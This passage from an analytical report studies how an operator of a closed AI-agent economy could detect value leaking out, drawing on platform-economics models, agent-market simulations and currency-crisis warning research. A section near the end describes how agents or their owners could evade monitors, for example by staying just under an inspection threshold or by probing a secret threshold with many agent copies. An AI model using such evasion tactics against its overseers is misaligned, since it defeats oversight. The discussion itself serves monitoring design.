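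Hagiu and Wright analyse other ways to limit leakage, several of which would distort the signals. If the operator restricts communication, messages will contain fewer payment references even if private deals don't decline. A price-parity clause, which forbids sellers to charge less elsewhere, encourages them to hide their outside prices, so the measured price gap shrinks. If the operator hides sellers who steer too many buyers outside, those sellers can become inactive, which may look like migration. An operator needs to log the dates of its interventions, or it will mistake their effects for changes in agents' behaviour.

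### Ratings and repeat business

The risk of dealing privately can fall while a platform's fee and the cost of leaving stay the same. Shreyas Sekar and Auyon Siddiq model this, and UCLA Anderson Review's *A Renter and Property Owner Meet on Airbnb* explains their model for a general audience. Good information about the other party attracts people to a platform, but it also makes private dealing safer. A host is more likely to offer a private booking to a guest with a long record of good reviews than to a stranger.

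In the market with the 5-credit cost of leaving, suppose that one in ten private buyers fails to pay. A seller who sold an 80-credit forecast privately would save 8 credits in fees but lose 8 on average to non-payment, plus the 5 for leaving, so she stays. The operator then introduces ratings that split buyers into two equal groups, with failure rates of 2% and 18%. Selling privately to the reliable group costs her 1.6 credits in expected losses plus the 5 for leaving, less than the 8 she saves. Half of these trades now leave the market, although no fee or price has changed.

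The less reliable buyers remain, so the average failure rate among buyers inside rises from 10% to 18%, and the operator should see more disputes per trade. Disputes are a lagging signal because they would rise only after the reliable pairs had left. The event to watch is the release of the ratings, or any change that lets outsiders read them, such as an identifier that agents can carry between venues.

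In Sekar and Siddiq's model, once the quality of information passes a certain point, the operator does best by raising its commission, because the users who value the platform most will pay it. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the threat of leakage keeps the fee down. A higher fee deepens the discount on privately sold credits, so an operator that raises its fee in response to an earlier leak can widen that price gap.

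Both earlier models concern single purchases, but *Platform Disintermediation with Repeated Transactions* (Enache and Rhodes, 2025) studies buyers and sellers who may trade more than once. Buyers need the platform to find a seller, so the first deal always happens there. The second deal happens off the platform if the platform's margin, which is its price minus what the seller receives, is larger than what the convenience of using it is worth to the buyer. The platform does best by charging more for the first transaction and less for later ones.

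In their numerical example, the platform earns more when buyers can leave. With figures multiplied by 100 for ease of reading, a good is worth 100 to every buyer and costs the seller 25 to supply, and the extra convenience of buying on the platform is spread evenly across buyers between 0 and 100. If buyers can't leave, the platform charges 225 for two purchases and earns about 153 per buyer. If they can, it charges 175 for the first and 75 for the second. Half of the buyers then make their second purchase elsewhere, but the platform earns 175 per buyer, about 14% more. Buyers will pay more for the first purchase when they know they can deal directly with the seller afterwards, and those who value the platform's convenience pay for it again on the second.

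The gain depends on buyers differing mainly in how much they value convenience. If they differ mainly in how often they want to buy, the platform loses, because the high first price drives away people who need only one purchase. Buyers in a data market would probably differ in both ways. Either way, profit is a poor measure of how much trade is leaving. An operator that prices this way has in effect accepted the later private deals, which count as leakage only if its rules still forbid them.

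Repeat trade also weakens the rule that small trades stay. If a buyer and seller of 10-credit records pay the 5-credit cost of leaving only once, to swap payment details and build trust, they save 1 credit on every later sale and break even after five private sales. The warning sign is a drop in repeat business, which none of the five aggregates measures directly. If 60% of pairs who trade once normally trade again within a month and the figure falls to 40%, the missing pairs may have found another way to pay, or the buyers may have been unhappy with their first purchase. The operator should therefore compare the figure with ratings and refund requests.

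### Open and rationed conversion windows

The leakage models involve payment in ordinary money, so they don't cover internal credits. Whether conversion demand or the price gap moves first has to be inferred from owners' incentives, and the answer depends on whether the conversion window pays everyone who asks.

Suppose the data market removes its cap and redeems any number of credits at one cent each, less a 1% charge. No owner would sell a credit privately for less than 0.99 cents, so the outside price can't fall much more than 1% below the official price. Worried owners would redeem their credits, so the pressure would appear in quantities, as conversion demand rises and the dollars the operator holds to pay for credits fall.

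Worry about the window can produce this. If owners think there is a 10% chance that the operator will close the window this month and that credits would then fetch only 0.6 cents, they expect to lose 4% on each credit they hold. They keep the credits they need for trade and redeem the rest. If the operator has issued a million credits and holds $5,000, it can pay for only half of them. When the dollars run out, the outside price can fall from 0.99 cents to 0.6 within hours. The price gap stays close to zero until then, so it gives no warning.

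When the window is open, conversion demand measures permitted outflow. It is also a leading signal of leakage, because the operator may respond with a cap, and owners who still want their money will then look for another route. The price gap could also move early if owners doubt the operator will pay on time. Credits that take 30 days to redeem might sell at a discount even without a cap.

A rationed window works differently. Suppose 50 owners hold credits and each may redeem up to 10,000 a month, so the operator pays out at most 500,000. In a calm month, 10 owners want to redeem 20,000 each and the others want to redeem nothing. The operator pays out 100,000 and refuses another 100,000. The other 40 owners have 400,000 in unused allowances, so they can buy the refused credits at a discount and redeem them. The gap then stays close to the cost of a disguised sale.

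If all 50 owners want to redeem 15,000, requests total 750,000 and no owner has spare allowance. Anyone who buys credits must hold them until a later month or spend them inside, so the outside price has to fall until enough owners prefer to keep their credits. Payouts stay at 500,000 whether owners want 750,000 or 900,000, so only refused requests and the price gap can differ between the two cases. Refused requests rise first if owners ask to redeem before they look elsewhere. If owners already know the cap and don't ask, the price gap is the only signal.

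When the window is closed, there is no conversion demand and credits have no official price. The operator can still estimate the gap from the prices of goods. If a forecast costs 5,000 credits inside and an equivalent one costs $50 elsewhere, a credit is worth one cent in goods, so a private price of 0.7 cents per credit means a gap of −30%. The closest human parallel is online games whose players sell game money for cash.

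The signals are most misleading when the operator changes from one regime to the other. If it imposes a cap during a surge in redemptions, payouts will fall, which could look like success. But the pressure has moved to the outside price, which the operator may not yet be tracking. It should therefore start collecting outside quotes before it tightens the window.

### Messages, compute and migration

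Private payment doesn't depend on the window, because no credits change hands, but it does require an agreement. In Xie and Zhu's model, the driver has to offer a discount and the customer has to accept it, and the driver's costs include persuasion and communication. Two agents similarly have to agree on a price and a way to pay before one pays the other, so payment references should precede private payment.

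Rejected offers add to the warning. Suppose the saving on a typical trade rises from 3 credits to 4, while most buyers still need a saving of 5 to accept. Sellers who don't know their buyers' costs may start making offers that buyers refuse, so references increase while little value leaves. That increase would come before the leak if trade kept growing, but would be a false alarm if trade stopped growing.

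Messages can also lose their lead as an indicator. An agent with a public payment address, such as one on a registry any software can read, doesn't have to mention it in a message. Two owners can agree by phone and instruct their agents afterwards. Filters also remove some of the evidence. Xie and Zhu note that Airbnb replaces email addresses and phone numbers in messages with a notice. An operator who blocks payment details should count the blocked attempts, since the messages that get through will no longer show how many agents tried to share them.

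The timing of unexplained compute use depends on a different comparison, between the price of computing power inside the economy and its value outside. If the operator sells a GPU-hour for 100 credits ($1) and an outside client pays $1.60 for the work it does, an owner gains by diverting it. Metered use rises while the diverted work runs, so this signal coincides with the leakage. Rationing redemptions strengthens the incentive, because an owner who can't redeem 100 credits could sell them for 75 cents or use them to buy a GPU-hour and earn $1.60. The price gap on credits and the demand for compute might then rise together, and compute demand could rise first if nobody has yet found a buyer for credits.

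Migration is likely to come late because agents still need the venue to find partners, as the buyers in Enache and Rhodes's model do. Suppose every agent makes ten equal-sized trades a month, one with a new partner and nine with old ones, and then moves all the repeat trades outside. Turnover inside falls by 90%, but the migration rate is zero because every agent is still active there. The rate would rise only when agents could also find partners easily at an outside venue, or when the inside market had shrunk too much to be a good place to find them. If a rival venue opened with plenty of partners, migration could come at the same time as the leak or before it.

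| Signal | Open window at a fixed rate | Rationed or closed window |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion demand | Rises early, before the operator runs short of dollars | Refused requests may rise early, but payouts stop at the cap |
| Price gap | Near zero until the window fails | Widens early, and further once no allowances are spare |
| Payment references | Rise before private payment | Rise before private payment |
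| Unexplained compute | Rises during diversion | Rises during diversion, which a wide price gap encourages |
| Migration rate | Rises late while agents need the venue to find partners | Rises late while agents need the venue to find partners |

### How agents could upset the order

These predictions rest on models of people and firms. Agents could find it cheaper to leave, act faster and behave more alike.

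Lowering the cost of leaving reduces the minimum size at which a trade leaves. In the market with a 10% fee, cutting that cost from 5 credits to 2 lowers the minimum from 50 credits to 20, but no further trades leave. Cutting it to 0.9 credits lowers the minimum to 9, and all 900 remaining trades leave. Payment tools could therefore improve for a long time without visible effect before a sudden loss of trades.

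Dealing privately will still cost agents something. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulates a market where AI agents hire each other for tasks such as data analysis. Every decision to bid, choose a contractor or assess the work uses tokens, the units of text that AI models process and that their users pay for. This overhead is the same for small and large contracts, and single-task contracts were not viable, so the researchers used contracts covering ten similar tasks. Agents could bundle trades in the same way to leave a market. If a pair arranges ten private purchases of 10 credits each together, they save 10 credits in fees, which more than covers a cost of 5 for dealing privately. Small trades could then leave along with large ones, and the number of trades would fall as sharply as their value.

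Cheap communication also does little to reduce the risk of fraud. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market in which one dishonest principal controls several seller identities. When an identity's rating falls below 0.3, the principal retires it and opens another with a starting rating of 0.8. A seller on an open venue could do the same, and buyers would have no operator to complain to. If fraud is common outside, the risk term in the condition for leaving could be high enough to keep large trades inside even when the fixed cost is close to zero.

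Agents' speed shortens the lead of any signal. In Xie and Zhu's data, scheduled deliveries leaked more than immediate ones, perhaps because customers had time to bargain or find another driver. Agents can bargain in seconds, so they have time to arrange a private deal even for urgent trades. An offer may then come only a minute before the payment, and a daily count would show payment references and leakage on the same day. Payment references could still lead total leakage if some pairs started weeks before others, because the first pairs' messages would come before most of the value left.

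In Hagiu and Wright's model, leakage is partial because buyers have different costs of leaving. If leaving cost every agent 5 credits, none would leave when the saving was 4.9 and all would leave when it was 5.1. Enache and Rhodes find that identical buyers can be easier to keep, because the platform can set prices so that nobody gains by leaving, without losing profit. But this requires the platform to know how much buyers value the convenience of staying. If a new payment tool cut the cost of leaving for every copy of an agent overnight, the old prices would no longer keep any of them.

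Agent Bazaar gives some indirect evidence that agents on the same model behave alike. In one of its simulated markets, five firms sold the same good for up to 365 days, and each customer compared three of them. With no special instructions, 87% of firms running Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt after undercutting each other, as did 67% of those running GPT-5.4. No firms running Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt. The rules and costs were identical, so the difference came from the model. However, Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and the firms went bankrupt rather than choosing to leave.

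Groups of similar agents could also form inside a mixed market. When Liu and colleagues told agents which family of models their partners came from, trade between families fell sharply. If private arrangements spread through such groups, leakage might look gradual across the whole market even if it is sudden within each family. An operator who computes the signals separately for each model would see the leakage sooner.

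### Simulated markets without an exit

A simulation could test the predicted order, because researchers can record every trade and know exactly when a leak begins. Existing simulations were built to answer other questions, and none of the three most relevant lets agents take value out of the economy.

In Diagon, 25 agents from five model families trade for 24 rounds. They must post their own tasks for others to do, and the only exit is removal, which happens to the poorest agent every six rounds. Liu and colleagues separately compared the market with agents completing their own tasks, and found that surplus per completed task, meaning the value of the work minus its computing cost, was 1.58 times higher in the market. On that average, an operator could take about 37% of the market's surplus before agents would do as well alone. Leakage could still occur at a lower take, since two agents who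 met in the market could trade privately and keep the benefit of specialising.

Other results from Diagon fit the model of repeated transactions. Pairs of agents that hired each other were far more common than chance would predict, so agents do form relationships that could later move outside Diagon. Contractors would lose some protection by moving, because Diagon guarantees them half of their winning bid and lets the buyer decide on the rest. Even with that guarantee, buyers underpaid for 14% of adequate work.

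In Agent Bazaar, the firms can only set prices and buy supplies, and the car buyers can only bid or pass. A firm leaves by going bankrupt. *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to modeling an outside option. Its agents, with profiles based on real players, can buy materials at auction or negotiate directly by private chat. Direct trades averaged 6.46 tokens (here, a game currency), about 6% less than the 6.86 average at auction. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower price to the lack of escrow. But the game allows both channels, and the tokens stay inside it. The activities they name include "recharges", which bring real money in, but they don't mention cashing out.

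Auction prices in the same simulation rose when bids outnumbered offers, with a correlation of 0.67. This supports one step in the argument about rationed windows, that agents' unmet demand raises a price that is free to move. It doesn't show that the price would move before value left the economy.

Diagon would be a practical market in which to test an exit, because its rules are adjustable and it can reuse stored task results, which makes repeated runs cheaper. Researchers would need to add a platform fee and a private channel with no fee and no guaranteed payment. They could open the channel at a random round in some runs and keep it closed in others, then use the closed runs to measure each signal's false-alarm rate. Running the market with an open conversion window and then with a capped one would test whether pressure moves from conversion demand to the price gap. Comparing populations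 built from one model with populations built from five would show whether uniform agents leave all at once.

The test would also need to distinguish agents that leave from those Diagon removes, which would otherwise count as lost. The researchers would choose the fee, the fraud risk and the cost of the private channel, so the simulation could show the order of the signals only under those conditions. It could not show how often owners of real agents would choose to leave.

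## How warning signals for currency crises have performed

Governments that fix an exchange rate face much the same problem as the operator of a closed agent economy. The central bank promises to exchange the national currency for dollars at a set price, and it keeps a limited stock of dollars, its foreign reserves, to do so. If enough people exchange their currency, the reserves drain until the government devalues or stops paying out dollars. Economists have monthly data on dozens of these episodes since 1970, so they can check which quantities changed beforehand.

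A currency crisis is more like a run on the conversion window than a slow leak through private payments, and some of the money leaves legally. The record of currency crisis warnings therefore helps in judging conversion demand and the price gap as indicators, but hardly at all in judging payment references, unexplained compute or migration. It is also the longest trial of early warning, because researchers published their methods and then saw how well they worked in new crises.

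### From an indicator to an alarm

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed the method economists call the signals approach. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, rebuilt it at the US Federal Reserve and set out each step.

Researchers first need dates for the crises. They compute a monthly index of pressure on the currency:

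*Pressure = % rise in the price of a dollar − weight × % change in reserves*

The index adds the monthly percentage rise in the price of a dollar to the percentage fall in reserves, with reserves weighted so that the two parts vary equally. If the price of a dollar typically moves by 2% a month and reserves by 8%, the weight is 0.25, and a month in which the dollar rises 6% and reserves fall 20% scores 6 + 5 = 11. Edison counts a crisis when the index is more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. Because the index includes reserves, it also detects attacks that the central bank fought off by spending its dollars.

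Next, researchers take one indicator at a time, usually as a percentage change over 12 months, and choose a threshold. The threshold is a percentile of each country's own history. For reserves, Edison uses the worst 10% of months, which means a yearly loss of about 9% in Thailand, 22% in Korea and 50% in Mexico. An indicator past its threshold counts as a signal that a crisis will follow within 24 months. Each month then falls into one of four groups:

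| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator past its threshold | A: hit | B: false alarm |
| Indicator within its threshold | C: miss | D: correct silence |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the indicator signals in calm months with how often it signals before crises:

*Noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]*

The noise-to-signal ratio is 0 for a perfect indicator and 1 for one that signals just as often in calm months as before crises. Researchers try thresholds that flag between the most extreme 10% and 20% of months and keep the threshold with the lowest ratio.

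An indicator can have a low noise-to-signal ratio and still miss most of the months in which it should signal. Suppose a country has 300 months of data and four crises, so 96 months fall in the 24-month windows before them. An indicator with a 10% threshold signals in 30 months. If 20 of those are in the windows, the hit rate is 21%, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and the ratio is about 0.24, which would be an excellent score. But the indicator gave no signal in 76 of the 96 months when it should have.

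Bespalova (2015), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly... signals of currency crises*, objects that thresholds based on each country's history produce the same number of signals for every country, whether its government is cautious or reckless. An operator who flagged the most extreme 10% of weeks would likewise get about five alarms a year even if nothing ever leaked.

The dating of crises also depends on the period the data cover. With data up to April 1995, Edison's index identified five crises in Malaysia. With data up to 1999, it identified only one, in 1997, because that year's movements were so large that the earlier ones no longer looked extreme. An operator that defines a leak as an unusually large outflow could likewise stop counting earlier, smaller leaks after one big one, and so lose the evidence for setting thresholds.

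### Which indicators did best

Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, scored 15 monthly indicators on 87 currency crises, using data from 25 countries. These are some of the best and worst:

| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises with at least one signal beforehand | Chance of a crisis within 24 months of a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate, against its trend | 0.22 | 58% | 62% |
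| Stock prices | 0.46 | 66% | 48% |
| Exports | 0.51 | 80% | 42% |
| Broad money ÷ reserves | 0.51 | 75% | 42% |
| Reserves | 0.58 | 72% | 39% |
| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 89% | 32% |
| Lending rate ÷ deposit rate | 1.32 | 63% | 24% |
| Bank deposits | 1.32 | 43% | 22% |

For comparison with the last column, between 27% and 29% of all months came within 24 months of a crisis. A crisis was therefore less likely than usual after a signal from bank deposits, and only modestly more likely after a signal from reserves.

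Two of the better indicators, the ratio of broad money to reserves and falling reserves, have close counterparts in a closed agent economy. The ratio compares the money that people could try to exchange with the dollars available to pay them. An operator can compute its equivalent by dividing the official value of outstanding credits by the dollars it holds. The counterpart of falling reserves is an operator paying out more dollars through the conversion window than it takes in.

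The parallel-market premium, which is how much more a dollar costs on the street than at the official rate, would be the direct equivalent of the price gap. It does not appear in Reinhart and colleagues' ranking or among Edison's 21 indicators. Edison adopted a list that Kaminsky and colleagues had limited to series available monthly for every country, and street prices seldom are. The best-performing indicator, the real exchange rate, is related to the premium. It adjusts the official rate for prices at home and abroad, so it shows when a currency buys too much abroad relative to what it buys at home. This is close to the goods-based estimate of the price gap. The indicator's success is encouraging for the price gap, but it doesn't test quotes from private sellers of credits.

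The ranking of indicators depends on what counts as success. In Edison's larger sample of 28 countries, the real exchange rate came first by noise-to-signal ratio but only 15th by the share of crises it preceded. It stayed out of line for long stretches before some crises, which produced many correct signals, but gave no signal before many others. The change in short-term debt relative to reserves signalled before 11 of the 12 crises for which Edison had data. An operator of an agent economy who relied only on the indicator with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio would miss leaks that start in other ways.

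Indicator rankings varied less across samples than thresholds and hit rates did. When Edison split her data by region, the real exchange rate ranked first in both Latin America and Asia. A signal from exports preceded 93% of Latin American crises, but exports were not among the three best Asian indicators by that measure. When she tried to reproduce the original study, she found 70 crises instead of 72. She used the same IMF database about two years later and suspected that revisions to the data explained some of the differences.

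More detailed data may give better warnings than national totals. Reinhart and colleagues report a test by Rojas-Suarez on individual banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela, in which the gap between a bank's lending and deposit rates had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.28 as a warning of trouble (lower is better). For banking crises, the economy-wide ratio of lending to deposit rates had a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.48. The two tests used different countries and slightly different measures, so the comparison is loose, but it gives an operator a reason to compute conversion demand for each owner as well as for the whole market, since an average can hide a few owners in trouble.

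### The test of 1997

Researchers had set their warning thresholds using the same historical data they used to score them, which makes any method look more accurate than it is. The Asian crisis, which began when Thailand devalued its currency in July 1997, gave them new data for testing.

Edison set her thresholds using data up to April 1995 and ran the system forward to 1999. She combined 16 indicators into one index, weighting each signal by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio, so an indicator with a ratio of 0.25 counted twice as much as one with 0.5. Six indicators were past their thresholds in Thailand in May and June 1997. Signals also built up in Korea, Malaysia and the Philippines before that summer, but very few appeared in Indonesia, which suffered one of the major crises.

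Edison's estimates for December 1996 were similarly mixed. The eight countries with the highest probability of a crisis were Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil, Colombia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Turkey and India, and all but India later had a crisis or lasting financial trouble. Indonesia and Korea had much lower probabilities. No reading of the index implied more than a 50% chance of a crisis within two years. She concluded that the system was a useful diagnostic tool but could not replace ordinary monitoring of each country.

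Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked what someone using three models designed before 1997 would have known in late 1996. Two of the models gave no useful forecasts, and the third was somewhat informative but unreliable. Bespalova cites their figures for the Kaminsky model at two alarm thresholds. When the model raised an alarm only if the estimated chance of a crisis exceeded 50%, it caught 9% of crisis episodes, and 44% of its alarms were false. At a 25% threshold, it caught 41% of episodes, and 63% of its alarms were false.

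Later results were mixed. From 1999, staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tracked several models in real time. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one long-horizon model did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on another long-horizon model was unclear, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did badly. A Bank of England review, *Leading indicators of balance of payments crises*, found that most studies claimed success but that the models were less accurate on data not used to build them. Thresholds for the five leakage signals, which have no track record, will probably also perform worse in use than on the operator's past data used to set them.

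### Why most alarms are false when leaks are rare

In these samples, more than a quarter of months fell in the period before a currency crisis. Leaks may be much rarer, in which case an equally accurate alarm would be less likely to be followed by one.

Suppose 2% of weeks come just before a leak, and a signal appears in 80% of those weeks and 10% of the others. Its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125, better than that of any currency indicator in the table. Over 1,000 weeks, the signal appears in 16 of the 20 weeks that precede a leak and in 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about one in seven, come before a leak.

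The general formula needs only the share of weeks that precede a leak, *p*, and the noise-to-signal ratio, *N*:

*Chance that an alarm is real = p ÷ [p + N × (1 − p)]*

At a noise-to-signal ratio (*N*) of 0.125, 76% of alarms are correct if 28% of weeks precede a leak, 14% if 2% do, and 4% if 0.5% do. The share of the real exchange rate's alarms that are correct would drop from 62% to about 8% if only 2% of months came before a crisis, although the indicator itself would be no worse.

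Alarms look more accurate when a longer period before each leak counts as the warning period. In a market with one leak a year, 2% of weeks are the last before a leak, but 23% fall in the 12 weeks before one. If the signal's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 14% to about 70%, but the alarm would tell the operator much less about when to act. Bespalova makes this criticism of the 24-month window, which treats a signal as equally correct whether the crisis comes next month or two years later.

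Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a rule that never raises an alarm is right in 98% of weeks in this example. Kahraman and Sariyer (2022) report that their statistical model for emerging markets was about 60% accurate on data held back for testing. That figure means little without the share of calm periods in the test data and the split between misses and false alarms.

Choosing the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio can also be a mistake. A very strict threshold might catch 10% of pre-leak weeks and flag 1% of calm ones, for a ratio of 0.10. The threshold that catches 80% of pre-leak weeks has a higher ratio, 0.125, so an operator following this rule would choose the strict one even though it misses 90% of pre-leak weeks.

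### Requiring two signals

The obvious remedy for false alarms is to wait until two signals agree. How much this helps depends on whether their false alarms have separate causes. Two signals are independent here if a false alarm from one in a calm week does not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and a hit from one in the weeks before a leak does not make a hit from the other more likely.

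The table covers 1,000 weeks, 20 of which precede a leak. Each signal has the 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate from the example. The third row assumes that when one signal gives a false alarm, the other does too half the time, and that both signals appear in 14 of the 20 pre-leak weeks.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Pre-leak weeks missed | Share of alarms that are real |
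|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
| Both signals, independent | 13 | 10 | 7 | 57% |
| Both signals, with shared causes | 14 | 49 | 6 | 22% |
| Either signal, independent | 19 | 186 | 1 | 9% |

A second signal cuts false alarms by nine tenths if it is independent of the first, but much of that gain is lost if the two share a cause, such as an outage at one model supplier. If they always moved together, the second would add nothing. Edison left some indicators out of her index because they were substitutes for others, and an operator should do the same. Conversion demand pairs better with payment references than with credits outstanding per dollar held, because a wave of redemptions moves both conversion demand and that ratio.

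Requiring two signals to agree also delays the alarm until the slower one arrives. If payment references rise three weeks before private payments begin and fee income falls two weeks after they begin, an operator who waits for both gets no advance warning.

### Early enough and steady enough

The noise-to-signal ratio does not measure whether an alarm arrives in time to help. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012) sets out what regulators need from early warning indicators (EWIs) and tests four of them on 25 banking crises in 27 economies. Drehmann and Juselius argue that a warning should come at least a year before a crisis, because data arrive late, officials watch a trend before reacting, and banks get a year to meet higher capital requirements. They also argue that it should come no more than five years before, because restrictions imposed during a boom are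 unpopular and lose support if nothing goes wrong.

The minimum warning time is much shorter for the operator of an agent economy, but the calculation is the same. If figures for outside prices take a week to collect, staff need a week to check them, and the rules require two weeks' notice of a fee change, a signal must come four weeks ahead to leave time for that change. An automatic limit on each agent's trades could take effect in seconds, so a signal that comes too late for a fee change may still leave time for a trading limit.

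Drehmann and Juselius scored each indicator separately at each distance from a banking crisis and found that the ranking changed with the distance. The debt service ratio (the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments) was extremely accurate in the last four quarters before a crisis and worse further out. The gap between credit and its long-run trend, measured against national income, worked well even five years ahead. Property prices were most useful two to three years before a crisis and much less useful closer to it. The published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), reaches the same conclusion about debt service at short horizons and credit at long ones.

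A 24-month window can hide how late a signal came, as Mexico's 1994 crisis shows. Edison found that reserves, broad money relative to reserves, and short-term debt relative to reserves each signalled once in the window, in December 1994, just as the crisis began. All three would count as having predicted the crisis. The real exchange rate had signalled in nine months of the same window. If agent economies followed this pattern, the goods-based price gap would give advance warning and the fall in the operator's dollar holdings would signal only as the crisis began, but this is evidence from one crisis in one country.

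Drehmann and Juselius also want signals that stay on. Two signals have the same noise-to-signal ratio if each appears in six of the 12 weeks before a leak and both appear equally often in calm weeks. But one might appear in each of the last six weeks and the other every second week. An operator who tightens the rules when the second signal appears and relaxes them when it disappears would change policy 11 times in 12 weeks. Edison's crisis probabilities had this fault, and their jagged monthly movements made them hard to interpret. Averaging over several weeks steadies a signal but delays it.

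### Judging a signal across thresholds

The right threshold depends on the costs of false alarms and missed leaks. In Drehmann and Juselius's model, acting costs the regulator money whether or not a crisis comes, but reduces the cost of a crisis if one does. So acting is worthwhile when the probability that an alarm is real, multiplied by the loss avoided, exceeds the cost of acting. If a leak would cost the data market $10,000 and early action would prevent half of that, acting on an alarm that is real one time in seven would save about $700 on average. That justifies spending $200 to check records, but not pausing trading and losing $2,000 in fees.

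Regulators rarely know these costs, and a simulation by Drehmann found that a very wide range of preferences was reasonable. He and Juselius therefore judge an indicator across all thresholds. They plot its hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and measure the area under the resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An area of 0.5 means the indicator is no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect.

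The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen week before a leak has a higher reading than a randomly chosen calm week. Suppose conversion demand was 7%, 9% and 12% in three pre-leak weeks and 4%, 5%, 6% and 8% in four calm ones. The pre-leak week is higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the area is 0.92. An alarm set above 6.5% would catch all three pre-leak weeks with one false alarm, and one set above 8.5% would catch two with none. The area reflects performance at both thresholds, and whoever bears the consequences of missed leaks and false alarms can choose between them.

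With only seven weeks of data, the area of 0.92 could easily be luck. Like the noise-to-signal ratio, the area does not account for how rare leaks are, so an operator still needs the base-rate formula before deciding how to respond to an alarm.

### When people react to the warning

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts about exchange rates or credits can change the outcome. Berg and Pattillo note that speculators who saw a sharp fall coming would sell at once, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could predict currency crises systematically. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* describes two further problems. A government may act on a warning and prevent the crisis, making the warning look wrong afterwards, which Bussière calls an "impossibility theorem". The warning may also frighten the market and cause the crisis.

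In the data market, if the operator published a rising figure for conversion demand, owners might redeem before a new cap arrived. If the operator instead prevented leaks quietly, its records would understate how well its signals work. For the signal with 16 real alarms in 114, preventing half of those leaks would make eight correct alarms look false. The share of alarms followed by a leak would fall from 14% to 7%, and the noise-to-signal ratio would worsen from 0.125 to 0.16. An operator could avoid this by recording what inspectors found after each alarm. It could also leave a random selection of minor alarms unanswered to see what follows.

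Evasion is the more serious reaction among capable agents. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are judged by it, because they adjust the measure instead of the behaviour behind it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want monitors that change and stay hidden, and would also withhold the details of the market's internal design from all participating agents.

A hidden threshold deters evasion, but it can also lead to more inspections of honest owners. Suppose the operator inspects any owner who asks to redeem more than 10% of her turnover in a week. An owner who knows the rule can ask for 9.9% every week and never be inspected. If the operator instead draws a secret threshold between 8% and 12% each week, that owner is inspected nearly half the time. However, an honest owner who normally redeems 9% is also inspected a quarter of the time, although she would never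 be inspected under the fixed rule.

Keeping the threshold secret also becomes less effective over time. An owner with 50 copies of an agent could set each one at a slightly different level and infer the threshold from which copies the operator inspects. Delaying the response and changing the threshold often would make this probing less informative, but a delay uses up some of the warning time the signal was supposed to provide.

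The larger problem with hidden triggers is that they weaken accountability. Tomašev and colleagues want a tamper-proof record of agents' decisions so that overseers can trace any harm to its source, and they want those who run the market's infrastructure to remain accountable. They don't weigh these demands against hidden triggers. An owner whose account the operator freezes under a secret rule can't show that the rule was wrong or that the operator misapplied it. The operator could tighten a threshold to hurt a competitor and claim it was for security. Outsiders could not calculate the false-alarm rate, and if only one in seven alarms about owners were real, six of every seven frozen accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

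Tomašev and colleagues compare hidden metrics to financial audits, in which a company knows the accounting rules but not which invoices the auditor will check. As a similar compromise, an operator could publish its rules and penalties, keep only the triggers for inspection secret, and impose penalties only on evidence that the owner can see and dispute. It could lodge each threshold with an independent overseer before using it, so that nobody could change it afterwards to fit a case. It could also publish old thresholds with their counts of hits and false alarms, but it would have to choose how long to wait, because even old thresholds would give evaders some idea of the next ones.

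## Evidence from marketplaces whose users deal privately

Online marketplaces offer a closer parallel than currency crises to two agents that meet in a market and settle outside it. Drivers, freelancers and cleaners find customers through a platform, and some then take payment directly to avoid its fee. Researchers call this disintermediation. Participants hide these deals, so each study needed a way to tell a private deal from a job that fell through.

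### Private deals that leave a location trail

Location data can reveal a private deal even when the payment leaves no record. Xie and Zhu studied a cargo app that tracks its drivers by GPS, so they could check where a driver went after a job was cancelled. They counted a cancelled job as a private deal if the assigned driver passed both the pick-up and drop-off points around the agreed time and the customer completed no similar trip through the app. They report that the rule agreed well with human reviewers.

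In 2019 the app introduced a 15% commission in 33 cities, on different dates. Drivers on the free plan had to pay it, while those with a monthly subscription were exempt. Among drivers who paid the commission, detected private deals rose from 3.92% to 7.87% of jobs. Exempt drivers showed no visible change, so a general cause, such as a slump in demand, is unlikely. Xie and Zhu also compared each city with a weighted mix of cities whose fees had not changed, chosen so that the mix's earlier leakage matched the city's own. On that comparison, leakage rose by an average of 4 percentage points in the 28 days after the commission began.

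Cancellations among the same drivers rose from 23.57% to 28.54%. Detected private deals account for about four fifths of that increase, so an operator who watched only cancellations would have noticed a change. But private deals made up only about 17% of cancellations before the commission and 28% after it. Cancellations also varied more for unrelated reasons. Among exempt drivers, the estimated change across cities had a standard deviation of 1.24 points for cancellations and 0.34 for detected private deals.

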